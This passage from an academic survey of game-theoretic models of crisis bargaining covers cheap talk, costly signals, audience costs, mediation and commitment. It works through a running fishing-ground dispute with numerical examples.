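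A target's willingness to fight also makes the threats it receives more informative. When Trager lowers the upper limit on the target's war costs, so that the deterrer thinks the target more likely to fight, a threat raises the target's estimate from 14 to 49 per cent. When he raises the limit, the estimate after a threat is only 26 per cent. A state with good options for responding may therefore receive fewer threats, but it should take them more seriously.

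The paper's evidence that talk reduces war is less convincing. In one of Trager's simulations, the probability of war is 14 per cent without communication and 4 per cent with it. But in his worked case, deterrers threaten 46 per cent of the time, and 34 per cent of targets respond by going to war whatever the deterrer then does. War should therefore occur about 0.46 × 0.34 = 16 per cent of the time, slightly more often than without talk. The simulations seem to leave out wars that targets start against bluffing deterrers. The 4 per cent figure matters for the paper's claim that free threats bring peace, but not for its argument that they can convey information.

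The same kind of risk can make a third party's words credible. In Trager's *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, a state voices support for a protégé that is in a dispute with another state. This support may embolden the protégé to risk a conflict. A state that doesn't want to be drawn in has a reason to keep quiet, so when it does speak up, both the protégé and its opponent can learn something about its resolve.

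### What a large demand puts at risk

So far the challenger has asked for everything or nothing. If it can also ask for part of the prize, the size of its demand may show how resolute it is, even if no one strikes first or punishes a bluff.

Suppose the fishing ground is worth 4 and can be split in half. Holders grant half to 80 per cent of the challengers that ask for half, but they grant the whole ground to only 30 per cent of those that ask for all of it, because many holders would rather fight than lose everything. An ordinary challenger that will not fight if refused can expect 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from the small demand and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from the large one, so it asks for half.

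A very determined challenger might value the whole ground at 10, a clash at 4 and half the ground at 3. It would fight even if offered half, so making the small demand is worth 4 to it. Making the large demand is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, so it chooses that. A holder who hears the large demand can therefore be certain that refusing it means war.

Trager gives two conditions for a demand to work like this. First, both sides must gain something from avoiding war, so that a state willing to compromise has a reason to want a compromise. Second, the other side must be less likely to grant a large demand than a small one, even when it believes the threat behind it. If it always granted a believable large demand, every state would make one. Fearon's 1995 model fails the first condition because one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and keeps the whole gain from peace, which is why he found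 that the other side could learn nothing from the size of a free demand.

Unlike most signals of resolve, a large demand doesn't require the sender to risk a war. In Trager's model, the sender decides whether to start one, so a weak sender can always avoid war, but it risks losing the compromise. The United States took this kind of risk in 1991, when it insisted that Iraq leave Kuwait in seven days, although Iraq had already offered to leave in 21.

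The model also explains why states offer compromises that make them look weak. The other side learns from a moderate demand that the sender might settle for less, or for nothing at all. States make such demands anyway when the other side is unlikely to grant a larger one. Trager finds that this kind of signalling often makes conflict less likely.

### Doves and hawks before an arms race

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study a security dilemma in which two states each decide whether to buy new weapons. Nearly every type of state likes it best if neither side arms, but would arm if it thought the other was going to. A very small share of types will arm whatever the other does. Each state knows only its own type.

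Without talk, this small share can be enough to make everyone arm. Suppose that arming costs a state $c$, that being unarmed against an armed rival costs it $d$, and that being the only armed state brings a small benefit $\mu$. If the rival arms with probability $p$, arming is worth $(1-p)\mu - c$ and staying unarmed is worth $-pd$. The state arms when

$$c < \mu + p(d - \mu)$$

Let $c$ be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with $d = 1.2$ and $\mu = 0.01$. One per cent of types have costs below 0.01 and arm whatever the rival does. If at least 1 per cent will arm, the condition for arming becomes $c < 0.0219$, so about 2.2 per cent will arm. Repeating the reasoning raises the share to 3.6 per cent, then 5.3 per cent, and by the eighteenth step every type arms. Nobody needs to be irrational or to think that the rival is likely to be aggressive.

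Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for this spiral the *multiplier condition*. In the simplified version here, if $F(c)$ is the share of types with costs below $c$, the condition is that $\mu + F(c)(d-\mu)$ is greater than $c$ for every possible cost. At each stage, enough types must already be arming to draw in more. If nearly all states had costs close to 1, the first few to arm would not alarm the rest and the spiral would stop. Baliga and Sjöström prove that their condition is necessary and sufficient for an arms race to be certain even when the types that always arm are very rare.

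They then let both states send a free message, "dove" or "hawk", before deciding whether to arm. Every type wants its rival to stay unarmed, which gives every type a reason to send the more reassuring message. But most types also want to know what the rival will do so they can match it, and some care about this more than others.

Three types of state are enough to show the result. A very tough state will arm in any case and only wants its rival not to, so it says "dove". A normal state arms only if it is almost sure that its rival will, and even then has no strong preference for arming. It also mainly wants an unarmed rival, so it says "dove" too. A fairly tough state, between these two, wants to do whatever its rival is most likely to do. It says "hawk" because, although this makes its rival more likely to arm, it will then know what the rival is going to do. Saying "dove" would make the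 rival less likely to arm but leave the state unsure of what the rival would do.

Of all these models, free messages have the largest effect in this one. When the types that always arm are rare enough, the probability of an arms race is close to zero in this equilibrium, but it can be one without talk.

The sorting is unusual because the toughest and the mildest states both send the message "dove". In Crawford and Sobel's model, the types of sender that choose a given message always form an unbroken range. Baliga and Sjöström get a different pattern because both parties talk and both act, so they have an action to coordinate on. Since the toughest states also say "dove", the message does not guarantee good intentions. Baliga and Sjöström's example of an insincere dove is Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep.

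The result does not hold in crises where striking first brings a large advantage, because many states would then attack even an opponent they expected to hold back, and talk can no longer reassure anyone. It also does not hold for the fishing ground, where a state that expects its rival to sail wants to stay home.

### Where talk tells nothing, or makes matters worse

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov study a similar security dilemma and find that free talk is useless. The main difference is that only one side speaks. Some speakers are "bad" types that always attack, while normal types attack or keep the peace depending on what they expect. In the notation used earlier, mutual peace gives a payoff of 1, attacking a peaceful party gives $g$, and being attacked while peaceful gives $-\ell$.

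If a normal listener keeps the peace with probability $q$, a normal speaker gets $q - (1-q)\ell$ by keeping the peace and $qg$ by attacking. Both payoffs increase with $q$, as does a bad speaker's. Every speaker therefore sends whichever message makes the listener most likely to keep the peace, and the listener learns nothing. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov suggest that a reply from the listener could help, which would bring their model closer to Baliga and Sjöström's.

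They also propose a fix that keeps the talk one-way. Sending the reassuring message would lower the speaker's payoff by a tiny amount, and by slightly more if the speaker is alarmed or bad. They claim that calm speakers will then reassure, the others will not, and the listener will sometimes keep the peace after a reassurance.

The proof has a gap. With tiny costs, the listener must respond only slightly more peacefully to a reassurance, since otherwise everyone would send one. But a speaker who expects so little trust does better to attack, and a listener who understands this should not keep the peace at all. With $\ell = 1$ and $g = ½$, the trust needed to keep the speaker from attacking is the two thirds found earlier. A false reassurance that earned this much trust would be worth ½ × 2/3 = 1/3 against a normal listener, so a cost that deterred it would hardly be tiny. The result that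 one-way free talk fails is much better supported than the claim that tiny costs repair it.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov also consider what happens when a private reassurance, this time a costly one, sometimes leaks and later generations can see whether peace followed. After a leak, everyone may come to expect peace if the reassurance succeeded or conflict if it failed, and either expectation can sustain itself. They therefore favour private channels unless the public is likely to rally behind a first success.

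Informative talk can also do harm. Joseph (2021) argues in *A Little Bit of Cheap Talk Is a Dangerous Thing* that states can raise the risk of war by communicating their intentions persuasively. The numbers in Trager's worked case show one way this could happen. Threats persuade some targets to comply but persuade others to prepare and attack, including targets whose opponents were bluffing. Peace talks may also do a kind of harm that these models leave out. If talking makes disputes less likely to end in war, states have less reason to avoid disputes and perhaps more reason to arm for them.

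Babbling remains an equilibrium even where informative talk is possible. Trager gives one reason to expect the informative equilibrium instead. In some cases, every deterrer that would really fight prefers it and so will try to make itself understood. Babbling then requires the weakest deterrers to copy a threat they would regret if the target believed it.

*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng 2025) develops a similar idea into a general test. Some types of sender may prefer the way a message would be read in another equilibrium. The receiver asks whether the remaining types would also want to switch once those types had switched. If they would, the other equilibrium is more persuasive. Unlike the standard tests for signalling games, this one can select between equilibria when messages are free, although it sometimes cycles between them without settling on one. In the fishing dispute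 with tough holders, the choice is easy because no challenger has a reason to prefer babbling. Resolute challengers get 3.25 when holders believe threats and 1 when holders ignore them, and ordinary challengers get 0 either way.

### A mediator who keeps secrets

Admitting weakness is dangerous because a strong opponent will exploit it. A mediator like the one in Aumann's game of Chicken, but who also hears each side in confidence before advising them, can reduce the danger. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares such a mediator, who can only make recommendations, with an arbitrator who can enforce a decision.

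Suppose that two sides dispute something worth 100 and that a war would destroy a fifth of it. Two strong sides would each expect 40 from a war. A strong side facing a weak one would win nine times in ten, so it would expect 72 and the weak side would expect 8. If the weak side admits it is weak, a strong opponent will accept no less than 72, which leaves the weak side 28 at most, so it is tempted to claim to be strong.

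A mediator can recommend an equal split when both sides are strong and sometimes when only one is. A strong side that receives this recommendation doesn't know whether its opponent is strong or weak. If $w$ is the chance that the opponent is weak, the strong side expects $72w + 40(1-w)$ from fighting. This is less than 50 when $w$ is below about 31 per cent, so the strong side accepts the split, even though it would have attacked an opponent it knew to be weak.

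The weak side that told the mediator the truth now sometimes gets 50 instead of 28. This makes honesty more rewarding, so the mediator can discourage false claims of strength without letting talks fail as often. Hörner and colleagues show that in their model a mediator who hides weakness this way can do as well as an arbitrator, even though either side can reject the mediator's recommendation.

The result depends on confidentiality. Hörner and colleagues find that simple forms of direct talk cannot do as well as a mediator, because each side hears whatever the other admits. In the 2010 version of their paper, direct talk still lowers the chance of conflict, and a mediator improves on it when conflict is intense or when the sides are very uncertain about each other. Both sides must trust the mediator to keep a secret, and a strong side must be willing to accept advice that it knows may conceal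 an opponent's weakness.

| Model | What deters the false message | Effect on conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Free threats over the fishing ground | Nothing | None: a fifth of disputes still end in a clash |
| Farrell and Gibbons | An eager buyer or seller who feigns indifference may lose the deal | No fighting in the model; talk affects whether the sides bargain at all |
| Trager, on threats | The target may prepare or strike first | Much less war in the simulations, but slightly more on the figures of the worked case |
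| Trager, on demands | A large demand may lose a partial concession | Often lower |
| Baliga and Sjöström | A fairly tough state that says "dove" stays unsure of its rival | Arms race falls from certain to very unlikely, if types that always arm are rare |
| Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, one-way free talk | Nothing | None |
| Hörner and colleagues | The mediator hides admissions of weakness, so honesty pays better | As low as an arbitrator could make it |

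## Theory: signals that cost something

Threats alone fail over the fishing ground because an ordinary challenger loses nothing by making them. The remedy is to attach a loss to the threat. A challenger can sink costs, for instance by holding a large naval exercise, or tie its hands by staking its claim so publicly that retreat would humiliate it. The choice between them matters a great deal, especially to the holder.

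### What the cost has to do

Michael Spence's degree example shows when a cost makes a signal reliable. Suppose employers pay 10 more to workers they think are able, and a degree costs an able worker 6 in effort and any other worker 12. Able workers gain 4 by getting the degree and the others would lose 2, so only able workers get it and employers are right to pay more for it. If the degree cost everyone 3, everyone would get it and employers would learn nothing about ability.

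The cost must therefore deter one type and still be worth paying for the other. Let $B$ be what a party gains if the other side takes it for resolute, and $C$ what the signal costs it. The signal separates the types if

$$C_{\text{ordinary}} \ge B_{\text{ordinary}} \quad \text{and} \quad C_{\text{resolute}} \le B_{\text{resolute}}$$

The workers all have the same amount to gain, but their costs differ. In a dispute, the costs are often the same, since a military exercise burns as much fuel whoever orders it. When they are, the signal can work only if a resolute party has more to gain than an irresolute one.

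Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, traces sinking costs and tying hands back to Spence and argues for adding two more mechanisms. A sender can pay now or later, and the cost can be fixed or depend on whether the sender carries out the threat, which gives four combinations. The two additions are *installment costs*, which are fixed but paid later, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, and *reducible costs*, which work like a deposit that the sender can recover by carrying out the threat. Real signals usually mix several of these, but the two older kinds are easier to understand separately.

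### Paying in advance

Suppose that a challenger can spend a sum on an exercise before it threatens, and that the holder yields to anyone who does so. An ordinary challenger gains 4 by persuading the holder. A resolute one that skipped the exercise would make a free threat, meet resistance and fight, which is worth 1 to it, so persuading the holder is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Any cost from 4 to 9 therefore separates the types. (At exactly 4, an ordinary challenger is indifferent, and the equilibrium requires it to stay silent.)

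When holding the exercise takes 4 from a challenger's payoff, clashes disappear. The resolute challenger nets 6 instead of 1. The holder keeps the ground against ordinary challengers, who make up four fifths of the total, and gives it up to resolute ones. Its expected payoff therefore rises from 2.8 to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, the same as if it could recognise each type on sight. The exercise still wastes 4, but the two sides would have lost 8 between them in a clash.

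A signal that costs less than 4 does not help the holder, because some ordinary challengers still bluff. At a cost of 2, one in eight ordinary challengers bluffs, so two thirds of signals are genuine and the holder is indifferent between yielding and resisting. It yields half the time, which makes a bluff worth ½ × 4 − 2 = 0. Clashes fall from 20 to 10 per cent and the resolute challenger nets 3.5, but the holder still gets only 2.8. At any cost $k$ below 4, the holder yields to a fraction $k/4$ of signals but would do just as well by resisting them all, so resolute challengers get the whole benefit.

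If challengers can choose how much to spend, resolute ones should settle on 4. Suppose that holders expect an exercise costing 7. An ordinary challenger could not profit from spending slightly more than 4, even if the holder yielded. A holder that sees a challenger spend that much should therefore conclude that the challenger is resolute and yield, so nobody needs to spend 7. The same argument rules out an exercise costing 2, because a resolute challenger would rather spend slightly more than 4 and remove all doubt. Game theorists call this way of ruling out outcomes the *Intuitive Criterion*.

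The result also depends on why the resolute challenger is resolute. In the example, it values the ground at 10. Suppose instead that it valued the ground at 4, like an ordinary challenger, but would lose only 1 in a clash instead of 4. It would be just as ready to fight, because a clash would still be worth ½ × 4 − 1 = 1. But persuading the holder would now gain it only 4 − 1 = 3, while a successful bluff is worth 4 to an ordinary challenger. Any exercise expensive enough to deter bluffers would therefore cost more than this challenger was willing to pay. Wasting money can show a state's resolve if the state wants the prize badly, but not if it is resolute only because it would lose little in a war, unless the signal also costs it less.

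### Paying only for backing down

Now suppose that a threat costs nothing to make, but that a challenger who threatens and then backs down pays a penalty of 1. An ordinary challenger that meets resistance will still back down, because −1 is better than the −2 it gets from a clash. If the holder yields with probability $y$, a bluff is worth

$$4y - (1-y) = 5y - 1$$

which is zero when $y$ is 1/5. In equilibrium, one ordinary challenger in eight bluffs and the holder resists 80 per cent of threats. Clashes fall only from 20 per cent to 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent.

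This penalty cannot eliminate bluffing. If nobody bluffed, the holder would yield to every threat, so a bluffer would never have to back down and incur the penalty. The penalty deters bluffers only if the holder sometimes resists, which means it will sometimes resist resolute challengers, who fight. An exercise deters bluffers even when the holder always yields, because they must pay for it before the holder responds.

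The holder gains nothing from the threats. It gets 4 in the 70 per cent of cases without a threat and expects 0 after a threat, whether it yields or resists. Its average is therefore 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, the same as if it ignored threats. The resolute challenger's average rises from 1 to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, and it never incurs the penalty. For the same reason, tying hands also works for a challenger that is resolute only because war does it little harm, which would get 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 instead of 1.

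As the penalty rises to 2, clashes fall gradually to about 13 per cent. Above 2, an ordinary challenger that has threatened would rather fight than back down, since its payoff from fighting, −2, is better than the penalty. The holder knows that every challenger who threatens will fight, so it yields to all of them, and every challenger threatens. The holder can no longer learn the challenger's type from a threat, but it doesn't need to, because both types would fight. There are no clashes, but the holder always loses the ground.

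| Signal | Ordinary challengers who threaten | Threats the holder yields to | Clashes | Resolute challenger gets | Holder gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free threat | All | None | 20% | 1 | 2.8 |
| Sunk cost of 2 | 1 in 8 | Half | 10% | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Sunk cost of 4 | None | All | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Penalty of 1 for backing down | 1 in 8 | One fifth | 16% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Penalty above 2 for backing down | All | All | 0 | 10 | 0 |

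### Where the penalty comes from

States rarely sign contracts that penalize them for retreating, but Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, suggested that a leader's own public can impose the penalty. He called these penalties audience costs and built a model of a crisis around them. At every moment in the model, each of two leaders can attack, back down or let the crisis continue. The longer a leader has stood firm in public, the greater the audience costs of backing down.

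When the penalty for retreating grows during a crisis, leaders who don't want a war have good reason to leave early. If the penalty over the fishing ground grew by 1 a week, an ordinary challenger could still retreat in the first two weeks, but after that it would rather fight. A rival that is still there late in the crisis has therefore given some evidence of its resolve, though it may also have stayed too long to back down.

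Fearon found that the visible balance of forces and interests has no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has begun, because leaders can take it into account before they start one. After that, the side with larger audience costs is less likely to back down. Fearon expected these costs to be larger in democracies, so he argued that democracies should back down less often and signal their intentions more clearly. Historians and political scientists still disagree about whether leaders in real crises behave this way.

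Trager (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, points out that the penalty also has to be large compared with the political damage from fighting. If the domestic damage from a clash lowered the payoff of the challenger's leader by 1, an ordinary challenger would get −3 from fighting, and only a penalty above 3 would commit it. Trager's estimates of how leaders lose public approval suggest that audience costs can be large enough, at least in some circumstances.

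### Why Fearon's leaders never bluff

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compares the two kinds of signal. Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, sets out a version of the sunk-cost game. A defender chooses how large a signal to send, and sending none means giving up the prize. A challenger then gives way or stands firm, and if it stands firm, the defender fights or backs down. Each side knows only its own value for the prize, which can lie anywhere within a range. A defender that would win a war with probability $p$ at a cost $c$ will fight only if it values the prize at more than $c/p$.

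In equilibrium, the defender sends either one particular signal or none, even though it could use signals of many sizes to show exactly how much it cares. The challenger only needs to know whether the defender would fight. A signal that is just worth sending for a defender barely willing to fight is enough to show this. A smaller signal would leave the challenger in doubt, and a larger one would add nothing. Nobody bluffs, because only defenders who would fight send the signal.

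This conclusion relies on the Intuitive Criterion. Slantchev adds that it also requires the most determined defender to value the prize enough to bear the cost of a signal that no bluffer would copy. Otherwise, some bluffing remains, though less than if signals cost nothing.

Tying hands also leads to all-or-nothing signals, but for a different reason. A resolute challenger over the fishing ground never backs down, so it never incurs the penalty for doing so. It might as well choose the largest penalty available, since a larger penalty makes its threat more convincing. If a challenger accepts a penalty of only 1, the holder can infer that it may want to back down. The equilibrium in which one ordinary challenger in eight bluffs therefore makes sense only if challengers can't choose the size of the penalty.

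Slantchev finds the same pattern in what Thomas Schelling called *threats that leave something to chance*. A state that would not deliberately start a war can still create a risk that one will start by accident. As the dispute over Berlin grew in 1948, Soviet fighters flew close to Western transport planes, and in April one of the fighters collided with a British plane, killing everyone on board. A resolute state would fight anyway, so it loses nothing by making war automatic if its rival resists. In Slantchev's model, some states that lack resolve do the same, because choosing a smaller risk would reveal that they lack it. They sometimes end up in wars they would rather have avoided by backing down.

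Fearon's other main result is that leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands brings a greater risk of war. The fishing dispute shows how both can be true once the challenger is also unsure about the holder. Suppose that no holder can strike first and that a quarter of holders are tough, meaning they value a clash at 1 and always resist.

With sunk costs, a bluff now succeeds at most three times in four, so an exercise costing ¾ × 4 = 3 is enough to deter it. Resolute challengers pay for the exercise and clash only with tough holders, which happens in 0.2 × 0.25 = 5 per cent of disputes. Their average net gain is ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 1 − 3 = 4.75. Ordinary challengers get nothing, so the average over all challengers is 0.2 × 4.75 = 0.95.

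With a penalty above 2 for backing down, an ordinary challenger that threatens gets ¾ × 4 + ¼ × (−2) = 2.5 on average and a resolute one gets ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 1 = 7.75, so every challenger threatens. The average over all challengers is 3.55, almost four times as much as with sunk costs. But every challenger that meets a tough holder now fights, so a quarter of disputes end in a clash, compared with 20 per cent if challengers could make only free threats. Challengers do better because they lose nothing when the holder yields and because ordinary challengers can now take part. Clashes are more common because ordinary challengers take part.

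So a fully credible signal can still make war more likely. But these models begin after a dispute has started, and a reputation for tied hands may prevent some disputes. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) estimates that larger audience costs would make the world more peaceful, because they also discourage potential opponents from starting disputes. In the fishing example, a holder that could tie its hands before any challenger appeared would get that benefit.

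### Signals that also change the war

In the models, an exercise is pure waste, but few real signals are. Slantchev mentions one that is close to this, the American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, which were expensive to install and would have made little difference to an all-out nuclear war. Troop movements are not pure waste, because the troops can also fight.

Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands. It sinks costs because the state has to pay for it whether or not it fights, and it ties hands because it raises the state's chance of winning and so makes fighting more attractive. When the model includes both effects, bluffing can occur in equilibrium. This may help explain why the reasoning that rules out bluffing in Fearon's model doesn't seem to apply in every real case, a puzzle Fearon himself raised.

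Mobilisation also makes it less clear which of the two signals is better. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation on crisis bargaining, argues that a state may do better to mobilise than to tie its hands, since the troops are useful if deterrence fails. A challenger over the fishing ground that spends 4 on fuel only sends a signal, but spending the 4 on an extra ship would also improve its chances in a clash.

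### When the strong prefer to look weak

It can be dangerous to infer that a silent opponent is weak, even if a strong one could always send a convincing signal. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) explains why. Like the deterrers in Trager's model who attack without warning, a strong side wants its rival to be unprepared if they fight, but it also wants the rival to know its strength while they are bargaining, and it cannot have both. China faced this choice before it entered the Korean War in 1950, and it moved its army in secret.

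In Slantchev's model, one side demands a share of a prize and the other accepts or refuses. Refusal means war, but the refusing side can first pay to mobilise more forces. In an invented example, the prize is worth 100 to each side, war costs each side 5, and the extra mobilisation costs 10. The side making the demand is equally likely to be strong or weak.

| The side making the demand | Chance of beating an unprepared rival | Chance of beating a prepared rival |
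|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | 90% | 60% |
| **Weak** | 20% | 15% |

Mobilising takes 30 percentage points off a strong opponent's chance of winning but only 5 off a weak one's, so it is worthwhile only against a strong opponent. The rival should therefore mobilise only if it thinks the chance that its opponent is strong is above one fifth.

With these figures, the model has an equilibrium in which a weak side always demands 39. A strong side demands 75 three times in four and otherwise copies the weak side. The rival refuses a demand for 75 with probability 0.88, and mobilises first. It refuses a demand for 39 with probability 0.4, and doesn't mobilise. For the strong side, the two demands are worth the same:

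$$0.88 \times 55 + 0.12 \times 75 = 0.4 \times 85 + 0.6 \times 39 = 57.4$$

War is worth 55 to the strong side against a prepared rival and 85 against an unprepared one. The large demand is a costly signal because it carries a much higher risk of war against a prepared rival. A weak side would average only 17.8 from the large demand, compared with 29.4 from the small one.

When the rival hears the small demand, it lowers its estimate of the probability that the other side is strong from one half to one fifth, the highest probability at which it is still willing to fight unprepared. Most sides that make the small demand are weak, but the fifth that are strong would much rather the rival refused, because a surprise war is worth 85 to them and the share they asked for is worth only 39.

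If peace on the weaker terms is at least as good for the strong side as war against a prepared rival, the small demand need not carry any risk of war. The strong side then gains safety by demanding less than it could have.

Counterintuitively, the model predicts that strong sides feign weakness less often when surprise is more valuable. If the strong side's chance of beating an unprepared rival rose from 90 to 95 per cent, only one strong side in five would feign weakness, instead of one in four. A rival with more to lose from surprise mobilises on weaker evidence, so strong sides have to feign weakness less often to keep it from mobilising. They feign weakness more often when mobilisation costs the rival more. At a cost of 15 instead of 10, two thirds of strong sides would do so.

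How often a strong side feigns weakness also depends on the rival's initial beliefs. If the rival initially thought the other side was 80 per cent likely to be strong, only one strong side in 16 would feign weakness. (Slantchev's formula implies this, although a sentence in his paper says the reverse.) Strong sides feign weakness just often enough that, after a small demand, the rival thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other side is strong. A rival that initially expected strength should therefore end up no more suspicious of that demand than one that thought the chances were even.

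The model has other equilibria, including one in which the two types always make different demands. Slantchev favours the one with feints because the side making the demand does better in it. His conclusion about democracies is in tension with Fearon's. An open political system may make it easier for a state to show its resolve, but it may also make it harder to hide that resolve, which the state must do to surprise an opponent.

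### Whether signalling prevents conflict at all

The resolute challenger for the fishing ground pays for an exercise because the holder must then concede everything. In *Signaling in the Shadow of Conflict*, Wolton (2018) lets the holder make a smaller offer instead, and finds that costly signals then convey no information in an ordinary war over territory.

In Wolton's model, only the sender knows how much a conflict would cost it. It can send a costly signal of any size, and larger signals cost more for senders to whom conflict would cost more. The receiver then makes a single offer, and the sender accepts it or starts a conflict. Wolton assumes that the receiver would compromise if it knew the sender's cost of conflict, but would otherwise offer too little to satisfy some senders.

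For example, suppose that two sides dispute something worth 100 and that each has an even chance of winning a war. War costs the receiver 10, a tough sender 10 and a weak sender 40, and half of all senders are tough. War is then worth 40 to a tough sender and 10 to a weak one. If the receiver offers 40, every sender accepts and the receiver keeps 60. If it offers 10, the weak accept and the tough fight, so it gets ½ × 90 + ½ × 40 = 65 on average. It therefore offers 10, and half of these disputes end in war.

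Now suppose that a tough sender could prove that it was tough. The receiver would offer it 40, which is just enough to prevent a war. But a tough sender that proves nothing rejects the offer of 10, fights and also gets 40. It gains nothing by revealing its type, so it won't send a signal that leaves it even slightly worse off. A weak sender would gain 30 by passing for tough, so only the weak sender has a reason to signal.

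The argument extends to any number of types. For any costly signal, the receiver will never offer more than the toughest sender using it needs to keep the peace, so that sender ends up with the value of a war minus the cost of the signal. It would have done better not to send the signal. Wolton proves that every type of sender therefore behaves alike, whatever the spread of costs and whatever the attitudes to risk.

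This holds for what Wolton calls *fixed-outcome* conflicts, in which the result of the fight doesn't depend on the offer that came before it. Most models of war have this form, and he thinks trials and many strikes do too. This finding could explain why uncertainty persists up to the start of a war, which critics of the private information explanation find hard to believe.

Signals can work in *offer-dependent* conflicts, in which the offer affects what the loser gets. Wolton's example is a campaign against a bill. If the campaign succeeds, the government drops the bill, and if it fails, the bill passes as written. A tough lobby that plans to campaign anyway still wants the government to write a milder bill, because it will get that bill if it loses. It is therefore willing to pay something to show that it is tough.

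A tough lobby is willing to pay less for the signal than a weak lobby would gain by deceiving the government, because the tough lobby loses some of the benefit if its campaign succeeds and kills the bill. The signal can therefore separate the two only if it costs the tough lobby much less. In Wolton's worked example, the cost of the signal is proportional to the cost of a campaign, and a campaign succeeds with probability $p$. Each type's campaign cost must be no more than $1-p$ times that of the type with the next higher cost. If half of all campaigns succeed, each type's cost must be at least double that of the type below it.

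If the possible costs form a continuous range, types can never separate completely. Lobbies might still sort themselves into a few groups, but this prevents every conflict only if the government is cautious enough to satisfy the toughest member of each group.

Wolton's result for wars seriously challenges the claim that costly signals bring peace, but it depends heavily on which side makes the final offer. As in Fearon's 1995 model, that side keeps the whole gain from avoiding war. Suppose instead that the two sides split that gain equally once the receiver knew the sender's type. A tough sender would get 50 and a weak one 35. Proving its toughness would be worth 10 to a tough sender, since it would otherwise fight and get 40. Passing for tough would be worth 15 to a weak sender. A signal could separate the two types if it cost the weak sender at least 1.5 times as much as it cost the tough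 one.

Wolton also acknowledges that nobody in his model ever sends a costly signal before a war, whereas real states hold parades and test missiles. These states may be signalling to someone else, or they may expect their rival to concede more than the minimum needed to keep the peace. In the fishing dispute, the holder has to concede more than the minimum because it cannot divide the ground. If it could, a resolute challenger would settle for a tenth, which is worth 1 to that challenger. Offering a tenth to every challenger would leave the holder with 3.6, compared with 3.2 under the best of the costly signals, and nobody would have to pay for an exercise.

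## Theory: when reading the other side's commitment costs the reader

Seeing the other side's commitment can leave a party worse off, even when the information is free and accurate. If a challenger can commit itself with a large enough penalty, and the holder of a fishing ground sees it do so, the challenger takes the whole ground. The holder gets 0, but would have averaged 2.8 if the challenger had known that the holder wasn't looking.

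### Why free information can hurt

Free information can't harm a decision-maker who has no opponent. Suppose a fishing captain gains 4 by sailing in calm weather, loses 2 by sailing into a storm and gets 0 by staying in port. Calm and storm are equally likely. Without a forecast, sailing is worth ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1 on average. With a perfect forecast, the captain sails only in calm weather and averages ½ × 4 = 2. A worthless forecast would do no harm, because the captain could ignore it.

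In general, if $s$ is the news, $a$ the action and $u$ the payoff, then

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\max_a E[u(a) \mid s] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,E[u(a) \mid s]$$

The left side is the value of choosing after hearing the news, and the right side is the value of choosing before. The inequality assumes that the chances $P(s)$ are the same whether or not the captain looks. Checking the forecast doesn't change the chance of a storm, but a rival who knows that someone is watching may behave differently.

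When states A and B choose simultaneously in the fishing dispute, each averages a payoff of 1 in the mixed equilibrium. Now suppose B sees A's choice before making its own, and A knows this. B will do the opposite of whatever A does, so A fights, because it gets 4 by fighting and 0 by conceding.

| | A gets | B gets | Clashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side looks | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| B looks in secret, and A still fights half the time | 2 | 2 | 0 |
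| B looks, and A knows it | 4 | 0 | 0 |

When A knows that B will see its choice, the total payoff doubles and clashes stop, but B loses its entire payoff. B is harmed because A knows that B will adapt to that choice. Looking in secret would have helped B.

B could publicly refuse to look. If $p$ is the chance that A then fights, fighting blind is worth $4 - 6p$ to B on average, which is more than the 0 that B gets as a known reader whenever $p$ is below 2/3. When $p$ is above ½, conceding blind is better for B than fighting blind. It is worth $2 - 2p$, because A may stay at home too. A has to know about the refusal, because if A wrongly believed that B was looking, it would fight for certain and B could get no more than 0.

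But A can reason the same way. Suppose that neither side looks and each thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other will fight. Each expects 4 − 2.4 = 1.6 from fighting, so both fight and get −2.

A player known to read its opponent's commitment does well in some other disputes. In the market game, a firm that sees its rival enter and stays out gets 1, compared with 0.75 when neither firm looks. Reading hurts the reader when conceding to a fighter is worse than mutual concession, as it is in any game of Chicken. The same condition determined whether free announcements help. In a security dilemma between two normal states, reading helps both sides, because a state that knows its rival will see and match its choice has a strong incentive to keep the peace.

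### Firm offers and crossed letters

The economist Thomas Schelling explored the advantages of committing first in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He described a strategic move as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Baliga and Sjöström (2019) base a formal model on this description in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*.

In one of Schelling's examples, two people haggle over a house, each knowing the other's true limit. Whoever makes a firm offer first wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. But suppose they bargain by post, and a letter binds its writer as soon as he signs it. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, which would bind them to incompatible prices and prevent a sale.

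Baliga and Sjöström apply this idea to territory. Two states each hold part of a disputed area. They decide simultaneously whether to challenge, by sending an army to occupy a larger share, or leave things as they are. Neither can call its army back. If both challenge, they fight. If only one does, the other sees the challenge and either concedes or fights. Each state privately knows how much money and reputation it would lose by challenging. This net loss can be negative, since some leaders gain at home by looking tough.

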